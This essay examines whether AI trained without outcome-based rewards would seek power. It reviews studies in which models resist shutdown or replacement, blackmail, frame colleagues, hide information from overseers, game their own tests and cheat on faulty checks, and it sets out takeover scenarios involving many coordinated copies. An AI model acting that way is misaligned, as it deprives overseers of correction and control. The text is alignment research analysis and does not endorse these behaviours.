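Nobody knows how to divide many hard problems into easier ones, either. Even an expert such as Dana Moshkovitz would not have known to ask a helper for the strange code behind the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Helpers could propose thousands of codes, but somebody would have to search them for a good one. If Ana chooses by testing which codes lead to a proof, she is selecting by outcomes. If she chooses by how promising they look, the search will tend to find proposals that look better than they are. If she doesn't search, she can only solve problems that somebody knows how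 to divide. Amplification passes the strict test as long as the first model does and nobody selects answers by how they turned out, but under those conditions it may not be able to solve problems that need a new idea.

### Rewarding steps that an overseer approves

A model trained to copy Ana's answers must also learn her phrasing and habits, which wastes effort and can make it perform worse than she does. Christiano therefore prefers to train this step with process-based reward from an overseer, who may have AI helpers. He thinks this is about as risky as imitation but more likely to keep up with outcome-trained systems. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun give Christiano and Jonathan Uesato most of the credit for the approach. They contrast it with systems such as MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, in which developers adjust the parts only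 according to how well the whole system performs.

A model can learn to reason from rewards that don't rely on an answer checker. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained one language model to play two roles. As the writer, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it compares that answer with an expert's and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward for identifying the expert's answer, and the writer gets one for fooling the critic. The training data contain only questions and expert answers, with no reasoning to copy.

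On a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24, a model with 1.5 billion weights scored 13.7 percentage points above the best alternative that also lacked a checker, and nearly matched a model trained with one. A larger model gained 8.2 points on general mathematics. The same method improved poetry, which has no checker. On the puzzle, however, the expert's answer is always correct, so a wrong sum is the easiest way for the critic to distinguish the model's answer from the expert's. Rewarding the model when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's is therefore nearly the same as rewarding it for being correct. The method also limits how good the model's answers can become, because the critic could identify an answer clearly better than the expert's as reliably as a worse one.

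An overseer who judges actions on their merits doesn't have this problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a project at Google DeepMind, developed a version in which the model never learns to set up rewards for its later steps. In a situation $s$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that leads to the highest total reward from then on. MONA favours the action

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big],$$

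where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Any long-term planning that the reward teaches has to come from the overseer.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. The model trained with MONA passed fewer of its own tests, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on them from the rewritten text. The data were artificial, and nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing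 the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as the permitted information allowed.

These experiments still used outcomes within a single step. The programming model's second reward came from running its program, so its training fails even the loose test. A version of MONA that used only the overseer's approval would pass the loose test. It would also pass the strict test if neither the model nor the overseer's AI helpers had learned from outcomes.

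Farquhar and colleagues also prove that approval can take a model beyond its teacher. Suppose that a chess coach has three moves to choose from and would go on to win 40%, 55% or 60% of games after them. If she is hasty and picks one at random, she wins about 52% on average. A pupil who always takes the move with the highest figure wins at least 60%. In general, if $r^A$ is the result that an expert would get on average from the next position, then the trained model satisfies

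$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_{\text{expert}}(s)$$

in every situation, where $V$ is the expected total reward. An imitator would only have matched the coach's 52%.

The proof assumes that the coach has exact figures for how well she would play from each position. She may know these from long experience, but she has no experience of playing as well as her improved pupil. To teach the pupil further, she would need figures for a player better than herself. AlphaGo Zero got such figures from the results of its games, but an overseer without results has to guess them.

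Overseers' guesses can still be useful when they are imperfect. In the programming and loan experiments, the overseers judged only part of what mattered. Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval in a small grid game, where an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice, and still found settings that produced good behaviour. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the game's ideal overseer with overseers trained from examples. The agent had done the task as intended 99.9% of the time with the ideal overseer. With the best learned overseer, this fell to 11.9%, though the agent never blocked the camera. Much of the shortfall may come from too little training, since Heath gave the agent at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

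Whether an overseer can approve ideas beyond their own understanding depends on what they have to judge. Many people can follow a proof that they couldn't have found, and AI helpers could explain the harder steps. Farquhar and colleagues therefore think an overseer should usually be able to estimate how useful an action will be without knowing how to finish the task. The overseer could also consult a team of researchers or a prediction market. But it is harder to see that a step will be useful than to check that it is valid. In the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to leading players, who recognised its brilliance only after the game. An overseer would have given it a low rating, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

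Overseers could run a copy of the model to see an action's consequences before they judge it, but their approval would then depend on outcomes again. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a frozen copy's decisions, and the model learned to signal nationality to the copy instead.

A model may also have brilliant ideas that it didn't learn from approval. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), Byrnes notes that supervising an AI's proposals can work very differently depending on whether its abilities come from reinforcement learning or from pretraining. If the model gets its ideas from pretraining, the overseer only has to recognise the good ones, but the overseer's own understanding is a much tighter limit when the model must also learn to produce those ideas from approval.

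### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a system in 2025 that would explain the world without acting in it. They call it Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. It would not rely on a single favourite theory. For a question $q$ and data $D$, it would give each answer the probability

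$$P(\text{answer} \mid q, D) = \sum_T P(\text{answer} \mid q, T)\,P(T \mid D),$$

where the sum covers the possible theories $T$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a theory is proportional to how plausible it was beforehand, multiplied by how well it predicts the data:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T).$$

Stomach ulcers show how this differs from imitating text. Doctors long blamed ulcers mainly on stress and excess acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked most of them to a bacterium in the 1980s. A model trained to continue medical books from 1980 would give stress as the cause. Scientist AI would treat the books as evidence of what doctors believed, which might be mistaken. Suppose it starts with a 90% probability that stress is the cause and a 10% probability that infection is. A trial then finds that antibiotics cure most patients, a result with a 1% probability if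 stress is the cause and 60% if infection is. The probability of infection rises to about 87%. If antibiotics would cure a new patient 70% of the time if infection is the cause and 10% if stress is, the system would put the chance of a cure at about 62%.

Selecting theories by how well they predict measurements could in principle escape the assumptions of the time, which David Silver and Richard Sutton think a model trained on human reasoning can't do. It could select a theory that no person had ever believed. But finding that theory would be difficult, because nobody can list every possible explanation of ulcers, let alone every possible theory of physics. A neural network would have to propose the promising ones.

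Whether Scientist AI avoids outcome-based training depends on how developers train that network. Bengio and colleagues discuss generative flow networks, a method that Bengio's group introduced in 2021. The network writes a theory, and training adjusts the network according to how well the theory fits the data, so that it learns to propose theories roughly in proportion to their probability. This rewards the network's own successful outputs, much as a verifier rewards correct answers, so it fails even the loose test if a good fit counts as a result. It might not count, because the score depends only on existing data and nobody has to use the theory. Statisticians also have a method that clearly passes the strict test, in which they pick a theory at random, simulate the data it would produce, and train a network to guess the theory from the data. Its weakness is that random theories are very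 rarely as interesting as the true ones.

Scientists also learn by doing experiments. Records alone might show that people who carry lighters get more lung cancer without showing whether the lighters cause it. Scientist AI could suggest an experiment for people to carry out, but the results would then enter its data because of its own suggestion, so it would meet only the loose test. Without such results, it would have to rely on experiments that people had thought of themselves.

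Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors. The public case for the system still rests much more on theory than on a large working version. Its advocates have yet to show that it could produce explanations as new as those outcome-trained models found in mathematics during 2026.

### Searching with a fixed model

Run-time search has the clearest record of new discoveries among methods that leave a model's weights unchanged. DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023, used a language model with fixed weights to write short programs and a checker to score them. It put the best programs back into the model's prompt with a request for an improved version, and repeated this cycle up to millions of times.

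Saving partial successes greatly reduces the number of attempts needed. Suppose a good program requires ten improvements, and the model finds each one once in 1,000 attempts. It would produce all ten in a single attempt only about once in $10^{30}$ tries. If the system saves each improvement and builds on it, it needs about 10,000 attempts in total.

One problem DeepMind chose resembles the card game Set, in which each of 81 cards has four features with three possible values. Players look for three cards that, on each feature, are either all alike or all different. The largest collection without such a trio has 20 cards. Mathematicians ask the same question for more features. With eight, the largest known collection before FunSearch had 496 members, and FunSearch found a program that produces one with 512.

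The result is small compared with the proofs of autumn 2026, but it is better evidence about what search can add to imitation, because DeepMind described how the system works. The main runs used an unmodified version of Codey, a commercial model for writing code. The researchers also tried StarCoder, an open model trained to predict code, and reported that the choice of model mattered little as long as it had been trained on enough code. A system can therefore find record-breaking programs even if its model would almost never write one in a single attempt.

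AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same approach to much longer programs and uses stronger models. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49 since 1969. DeepMind also tested it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution on about three-quarters of them and improved on it on about a fifth. Its Gemini models had been trained with reinforcement learning, so AlphaEvolve is weaker evidence than FunSearch of what search can do with a model trained only by imitation.

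Both systems need a checker that can score thousands of candidates quickly and tell a slightly better one from a slightly worse one. Many mathematical constructions and computer programs can be scored this way, but a theory of consciousness or a plan for a new institution cannot, and even a proof may score zero until it is complete. The model also doesn't learn from its success, so FunSearch's model was no better at the next problem after finding the collection of 512.

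Search can still speed up the development of later models without breaking the loose rule. AlphaEvolve made one of the main calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. This speedup did not require training Gemini on AlphaEvolve's successes.

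## Would a system made superhuman without outcome-based training seek power?

A system that became superhuman without outcome-based training would probably be less inclined to seek power than one trained on outcomes. But it could still pick up that tendency from human writing, from its instructions, or from a model it learned to copy.

Outcome-based training reinforces any behavior that led to a good result, whether or not people would approve of it. Suppose developers train an agent to run an online shop and reward it for the year's profit. In some practice runs, the agent hides a bad month from the owner, who would otherwise have closed the shop. In others, it saves a spare password and keeps trading after the owner tries to pause it. If those runs end with more profit, training makes the agent more likely to hide losses and save passwords. Deceiving people and gaining control help with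 many goals, so an agent trained on many long tasks might learn to do both across a wide range of situations.

Prediction training doesn't reward a step for leading to a good outcome, so a pretrained model becomes more likely to write about keeping a spare password only if people wrote about it. The essay *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* concludes that pure language models have no reason to lie strategically, because their training doesn't teach them to plan ahead. Imitation is also less likely to produce unexpected behavior. If developers reward a simulated robot for covering distance, it may learn to walk, or it may exploit a simulator error that throws it across the room. If they instead train it to copy recordings of people walking, it can do well only by walking.

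Rewards train a model to seek power only if doing so earns more reward during training, and having money or allies doesn't improve a model's score on a mathematics problem. One reader of the essay made a similar point about OpenAI's early reasoning models, which learned to answer questions correctly rather than to accomplish things in the world. The author agreed that such training was less dangerous, but expected training on real-world tasks to become common.

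### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people would very probably not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained total control of humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had that control. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from a person.

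*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) supports this with a formal result about an imitator in a world that never resets, where it can't undo its mistakes. If an event would be unlikely with the human demonstrator in charge, the result limits how likely it can be with the imitator in charge. When it is unsure, this imitator asks the demonstrator what to do, which today's language models don't do.

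Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that imitators are dangerous anyway. The arguments come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, David Krueger, Gwern Branwen, and Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Christiano thinks his own argument is only possibly correct, and Branwen offered his as a story worth discussing.

| Argument | How the imitator would become dangerous | Cohen and Hutter's reply |
|---|---|---|
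| Attention director (Yudkowsky, 2008) | A part of the imitator that decides what to think about seizes resources to predict better | It would have no reason to think that its choices affect the outside world |
| Cartesian demon (Christiano, 2016) | The imitator explains its data as a broadcast by distant intelligent beings, who later insert harmful "mistakes" | The data have a simpler explanation that leaves out the beings |
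| Simplicity of optimality (Krueger, 2019) | Doing a task in the best possible way is a simpler idea than doing it as a person would, so the imitator learns that instead | An advanced imitator could easily tell human actions from optimal ones |
| Character destiny (Branwen, 2022) | The imitator concludes that it is in a story about an AI taking over, and continues the story | Human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of one wouldn't either |
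| Rational subroutine (Yudkowsky, 2023) | Imitating human planning requires an ability to plan, which discovers that taking control is the best plan | People don't plan that thoroughly, and working out a plan doesn't carry it out |
| Deceptive alignment (adapted from Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) | A part with its own goals imitates well during training to protect itself, then pursues those goals | It would have no reason to know about training, which would also wear it away |

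### A goal-directed part inside a predictor

The attention-director argument starts from the fact that imitating people means predicting what they would do. Suppose a model has to continue a letter by a retired sailor. Its computation is limited, so some part of it may direct that computation to the sailor's spelling, his grudges or the year he was writing. These choices serve the goal of accurate prediction. Yudkowsky argues that most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so a sufficiently clever director of attention would try to take over the world's computers first.

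Cohen and Hutter note that taking control helps mainly with long-term goals, and predicting the next word is a very short-term one. But most of their reply compares two beliefs the director might hold about the consequences of its choices. In Model N, a choice affects only the calculation of the current prediction. In Model M, a choice changes the state of a particular computer on Earth and, through that computer, can affect everything else.

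Both models can include the sailor, his ship and the rest of the world, since the director needs to know about them. They differ only in whether the director's choices can change them. Engineers build computers so that a calculation has no effect on its surroundings until it produces an output. The director has therefore never seen one of its choices affect the world before the calculation ended. Anything that happens afterwards comes too late to improve the prediction. Model N explains all of the director's experience and covers everything the director needs for its goal.

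If Model N is also much simpler, the director is unlikely to take Model M seriously. Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M needs more than a detailed picture of Earth, even though that picture already includes the computer that runs the director. The picture includes only the choices the director actually makes, but to decide between options, the director must also work out what would follow from choices it never makes. For each option, Model M needs an extra rule that changes the state of the right computer and then follows the effects through the world. Model N treats the choice as a variable that the director can set directly. Model N doesn't include an outside world that the director could influence, so a director that relies on it has no reason to look for a way to do so.

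This reply is most convincing for pretraining, where the documents are fixed. It depends on the extra rule being complicated, but nobody has measured how complicated that rule is for a model trained on thousands of descriptions of computers, neural networks and hacking. The reply also assumes that the director optimizes only the current prediction. If developers kept retraining a model on its own conversations, a director that optimized accuracy across many predictions could improve it by making users more predictable, and the training data would contain evidence that it could influence them.

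Cohen and Hutter answer the deceptive-alignment argument partly in the same way, since a part of the network with information only about the current calculation can't plan for the end of training. They add that the deceptive part would contribute nothing during training, because it would only approve the output of another part that imitates people, and approving takes no intelligence. Training would tend to replace it with something simpler or more useful. They hold this view less firmly because it depends on how developers design the network.

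The disagreement with Christiano is unresolved. He and Cohen debated the Cartesian demon online in 2021, and Cohen and Hutter say they have since struggled to get clarity on a central point. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues accept that imitation has safety benefits but doubt that it can make a model more capable than the people it copies.

### Imitators that no longer resemble people

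The safety argument can't fully apply to a superhuman system, because its abilities distinguish it from people. The argument might still apply to the system's aims, depending on how the system became superhuman.

Attempts to seize power are rare in most situations that people write about, so sharpening should usually suppress them. But it would strengthen milder habits that most people share, such as defending their own position. If 60% of the people in a model's data would resist handing over a project when asked, power sampling with an exponent of 4 would make the model resist about 84% of the time.

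Making an imitation of a human think faster needn't change its goals, but it makes the historical evidence less reassuring. Many people have tried to conquer as much of the world as they could, and they failed partly because they lacked the ability. A faithful imitation of an ambitious general that thinks ten thousand times faster than he did might succeed. Very few people would accept human extinction, which makes extinction less likely but offers little protection against dictatorship.

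Running many copies makes rare behaviour more likely to appear in at least one of them. If one run in 10,000 behaves like a person who would seize power given the chance, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 independent runs will behave this way. Requiring a majority of the copies to approve each important action would almost eliminate this risk, unless something in their shared situation led most of them to make the same choice.

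An imitator that keeps learning from its results is no longer purely an imitator, and it may lose traits it copied. For example, a system might begin as a copy of an honest salesperson but become less honest if developers then update it on monthly sales. Keeping the system purely imitative would avoid this, but the system would miss whatever it could have learned from its results.

A model asked to act as a better mind than any human has no human example to imitate. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested something close to this in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*. They trained models to imitate answers that an AI had revised to fit a set of written principles. One set described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, which pursues excellence and has dignity and autonomy. Another described an obedient subordinate, and a third required only helpful and harmless behaviour.

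Del Pinal and colleagues found that the virtuous versions of Mistral-7B agreed with more statements about wanting power, capabilities or freedom from oversight than either of the other versions. They also gave larger models the role of a workplace assistant that learns from staff emails of a plan to replace it or restrict its access. The virtuous versions acted against such plans more often than the subordinate ones. The training used no reinforcement learning, so people can give a model a preference for independence just by asking it to imitate an admirable character. However, the measure of resistance ranged from asking for reconsideration to blackmail, and much of the behaviour it counted would be reasonable in a human employee.

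### Drives from text, prompts and teachers

Human writing contains ambition, fear of death and many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested how much the material about AI matters. The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights each, changing only what the training text contained about AI. They then described situations to each model and asked whether an AI assistant would take an acceptable action or one, such as avoiding shutdown, that would help with many bad goals. Only some of the questions covered the same situations as the documents added to the training text.

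| Training text | Bad action chosen, situations covered by the added documents | Bad action chosen, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the result for ordinary web text may reflect indifference more than a drive. The large differences between the models still show that they learned expectations about AI from their training text. Much of the effect remained after further training by imitation and on human-style preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The models only picked answers to questions,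 so these results don't show what they would do with real tools.

Someone can also give an imitator a goal. A reader of *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* pointed out that a sufficiently capable model becomes an agent when prompted to keep pursuing a goal with certain tools. In this agent loop, software carries out each action the model writes, returns the result and prompts the model for the next action. This weakens Cohen and Hutter's reply to the rational-subroutine argument. They observe that a plan for manufacturing computers produces no computers unless something sends the emails and pays the bills, but an agent loop can do both. The plan may still be one that a human manager would make, and such a manager would secure a budget and keep access to the accounts but would be unlikely to attempt a coup.

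Instructions have a very large effect on whether models express instrumental drives. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that invite behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying or hiding unwanted actions, with another model judging the answers. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) applied this test to three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 in two sizes. Each task included a short added instruction that either encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task or told it to be transparent and accept being overridden.

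| Model | Instrumental answers when encouraged | Instrumental answers when told to accept control |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights, base | 66% | 24% |
| 4 billion weights, trained to follow instructions | 72% | 4% |
| 4 billion weights, trained to reason at length | 82% | 10% |
| 30 billion weights, base | 60% | 25% |
| 30 billion weights, trained to follow instructions | 82% | 3% |
| 30 billion weights, trained to reason at length | 73% | 4% |

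Changing the instruction moved the rate by 35 to 79 percentage points, far more than the difference between the two kinds of further-trained model. The base models gave many instrumental answers even without further training, and telling them to accept control worked less well, partly because base models don't reliably follow instructions. A system trained only to predict may therefore have weaker drives of its own but be harder to restrain with a prompt.

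A teacher model can also pass on drives. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on example answers that treated an AI's continued operation as worth preserving. In one new scenario, such a model worked on a university help desk during a change of accounts. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, but the model kept recommending that the university keep it running. Examples can also have this kind of effect without mentioning survival or power. *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* recounts a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which models learned to imitate examples of cheating on harmless tasks, such as writing poetry, and then fantasised about establishing dictatorships. A student that copies an outcome-trained teacher could inherit its drives in either way, even if the student itself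 was never trained with rewards.

### Does more outcome-based training produce more instrumental behaviour?

Finished models from different companies differ in much more than their rewards, so comparing them can't answer this question. Alparslan and colleagues instead tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on InstrumentalEval at 16 points during its training. It gave instrumental answers to 25% of the tasks after imitation and 38% after training on preferences. During outcome-based training, the rate rose to 46% by step 200, then fell to 12% by the end. In a version with 32 billion weights, the rate fell from 36% after imitation to 22% after outcome-based training.

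The simplest prediction, that more outcome-based training means more instrumental behaviour, therefore failed for these models. This may be because their rewards came from short tasks such as mathematics and programming, where avoiding shutdown or gathering resources doesn't help. But the measurements are rough. With 76 tasks, the final 12% is only nine answers, and the two judging models agreed on only 55% of answers at the peak. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write more than that before they answer, so some of the late decline could come from unfinished responses. The model's imitation stage also used reasoning written by other outcome-trained models, so they had influenced it before its own rewards began.

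Models misbehave more after training in which they can earn reward by cheating. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which it could pass by exploiting loopholes. They measured misbehaviour in unrelated situations. In one, an AI assistant at a trading firm could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

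But when a prompt during training said that cheating was acceptable, the model cheated just as much but misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. The reward was the same with and without the prompt, so reinforcing cheating was not enough to cause the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining links cheating with being a bad agent in general, and that the prompt keeps training from activating this link. On this account, the drives come from human text and outcome-based training brings them out. Training the model first on 56,000 documents that described cheating as acceptable did not help. The model repeated the documents' view when asked, but after outcome-based training it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on them.

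*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski et al., 2026) also suggests that rewards can strengthen drives they did not create. Supervised training first gave a model goals, and reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward then amplified instrumental behaviour rooted in those goals. A control model without the goals mostly did not show this behaviour.

Tests of leading models provide less information about causes. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), researchers at Palisade, who study whether models resist shutdown, have suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming may be partly responsible for such resistance. The evidence review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the support for self-preservation as weak but positive, based on two studies. In one, the model could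 preserve its goal only by taking a harmful action, so a model that took it may just have been solving the problem it was given.

We would most expect outcome-based training to teach power-seeking when extra money, time or access raises the reward. In the experiments that varied this kind of training, they did not. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a base model, one on the results of long tasks and the other on human demonstrations, until they were about equally skilled, and then give both the same opportunities to gain control.

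## Are speed, numbers and breadth enough to decide the risk?

Speed, numbers and breadth are enough for a catastrophe if people misuse them, and they probably bring quality superintelligence closer. But they would let AI overcome all human opposition only if the copies shared an aim. Any of these three outcomes could count as "decisive", and people who disagree about how dangerous a merely fast and numerous AI would be are often thinking of different ones.

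### Power to overcome all opposition

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He imagines an AI gaining this advantage through "cognitive superpowers", such as improving its own design, hacking, manipulating people and inventing weapons. Some of these require better thinking than people can do, for instance to make a plan that no human could anticipate. Others depend more on the amount of work. For example, enough ordinary security researchers could find a great many flaws in the world's software.

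Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a population of AIs could defeat humanity without superpowers. He assumes an AI that can do little more than what a person working remotely from a computer could do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy, so its developer could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to fit more copies on each. Karnofsky thinks people should worry about them as they would about a planet full of skilled humans trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

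The copies would need servers that people couldn't shut down. Karnofsky suggests that they might persuade or blackmail people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers look as if they were doing ordinary work. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people could always act on them in time, because the AIs might wait until they could win together, as rebels in a civil war tend to do. Limiting the number of AIs might not help either, because a single AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself and start earning money to rent more.

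The number of copies follows from two quantities:

$$\text{copies running for a year} = \frac{\text{operations used in training}}{\text{operations per second for one copy} \times 3.15 \times 10^7}.$$

For a system that might arrive around 2036, Karnofsky assumed that training would take $10^{30}$ operations and that each copy would use $10^{14}$ operations a second. The same amount of computation as training could then run roughly 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

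Current models take much less computation to train than the one in Karnofsky's example. One speculative estimate is that training Anthropic's Claude Mythos took $10^{27}$ operations. A language model needs about two operations per token for each weight it uses. Developers don't publish how many weights their models use per token or how fast they run, but a model that used 500 billion weights per token and wrote 100 tokens a second would need $10^{14}$ operations a second, the same as in his example. The computing power used to train one model could then run about 320,000 copies for a year, a thousand times fewer than he calculated.

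Each copy can work around the clock, which is about 4.4 times as long as a full-time employee works. If it also works three times as fast, 320,000 copies do as much as 4.2 million people, or about one for every 1,200 people of working age. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. Large companies own more computers than a single training run uses, which raises the estimate, but chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, which lowers it. If training runs grew fourfold each year and each copy needed no more computing power, the number of copies would reach Karnofsky's 300 million in five years. Today's models are not dependable remote workers, since the best finish week-long software tasks only about half the time.

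The number of copies doesn't depend on whether developers rewarded the model for results, so imitators could be just as numerous. However, Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity, and he left the explanation of why they would for later essays. If the copies have no shared aim of their own, that assumption fails, though they would still exist and earn money. A copy that keeps a shop's books would have no more reason to join forces with one that designs bridges than a human bookkeeper has to conspire with a human engineer.

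Without that premise, Karnofsky's reply to a common objection fails too. The objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so none of them could overpower all the others. He answers that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. That is true if the AIs side with each other, but otherwise the total overstates the strength of any one group of them.

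A shared aim could still arise without outcome-based training. Copies of one model share any inclination it picked up from human writing or a teacher, so the same cue could lead many of them to pursue the same aim. How much power they could gain would then depend on what people had already let them control. Karnofsky expects companies to use AI throughout the economy, perhaps including in robots and weapons, because it is profitable. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that adoption will take decades, that people and organisations will keep control, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of many people's jobs. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people would have much more time to notice a problem before the copies controlled anything vital.

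### People who supply the aim

An owner can give a million copies a shared aim by giving them all the same instructions, so the copies need no drives of their own. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) discusses this kind of danger, including how AI could be catastrophic even if it were aligned, meaning that it had the aims its developers intended.

One danger is that a small group could use AI to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, who sometimes leak documents or refuse to fire on a crowd. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that leaders could remove this check by replacing these people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves.

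Much of this work would not require superhuman thought. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees for a population of some 16 million, but they couldn't read everything people wrote. Suppose a country's 50 million people each write 2,000 words of messages a day. Reading them all would take more than 800,000 people working eight-hour days. At ten cents per million tokens, a small language model could do it for about $13,000 a day. It might understand the messages no better than a bored clerk, but that could be enough to find the organisers of a protest.

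Breadth matters more for weapons, because making one can require knowledge from several specialities, which few people have. In 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI released models with stricter safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help people with little training make biological weapons. Those models had received outcome-based training, but much of the relevant knowledge comes from text. Researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute showed this in 2025 by removing documents about dangerous biology from a model's pretraining data. The model then knew much less about the subject and was hard to teach it afterwards, while its other abilities hardly changed. A model trained only to imitate could therefore give dangerous help. Its user would still need materials, as well as laboratory skills that are harder to learn from text.

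Hacking probably benefits more from outcome-based training, because a computer can quickly check whether an attack works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes early evidence that the company's Astra model may have "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI responded by restricting Astra to more secure research environments. Astra had been trained with reinforcement learning, so this evidence doesn't show that an imitator could do the same. But many real attacks use known flaws that nobody has fixed, and large numbers of imitators could search for those.

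A model without aims of its own can still be misused. If it only continues text, it will continue a user's harmful plan where a human accomplice might have second thoughts. Developers can teach a model to refuse without outcome-based training, either by having it imitate refusals or by rewarding answers that an overseer approves of. But anyone who obtains the weights can train the refusals away.

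Defenders can also use many fast AIs. A hospital could have copies of an AI look for flaws in its computers, and public health officials could have them watch for unusual outbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on this sort of resilience to prevent catastrophes. But they also argue that adoption is slow, which makes the task harder, because an attack requires only one capable group while the defence may depend on thousands of hospitals, water companies and local governments that take years to change how they work.

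Steven Byrnes takes such dangers seriously but doesn't think they explain why he is so pessimistic. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he describes a large group who put the chance of human extinction from AI between 5% and 50%. He thinks they probably worry at least as much about bioterrorism and dictatorship as about ruthless AI. Byrnes belongs to a smaller group that considers even a 50% chance of survival far too optimistic. He is more pessimistic because he thinks systems that choose actions for their consequences and can go far beyond human knowledge would be ruthless by default.

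The two groups may partly disagree about which outcome would be worst. An engineered pandemic could kill much of humanity and still leave survivors able to rebuild, whereas an AI that had taken control might keep it forever. A dictator whose soldiers and police were all machines could also be very hard to remove. Misuse might therefore cause permanent harm without a system that fits Byrnes's description, although humanity would probably survive.

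### Building a more intelligent successor

Fast and numerous AIs could also help researchers build a better thinker than themselves, which is what Bostrom calls indirect reach.

An imitator could learn outcome-based training from papers and textbooks, which describe it in detail, and the central calculation takes only a few lines of code. Even if the system could never invent a new science, it could write practice problems, build checkers and run the training, as many engineers already do. It would not need to want a more powerful successor. If someone asked an imitator of AI researchers to improve a model, it would do what AI researchers do, which in 2026 includes rewarding models for results. Companies have strong commercial reasons to continue this practice.

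METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on data that the company doesn't publish. The METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

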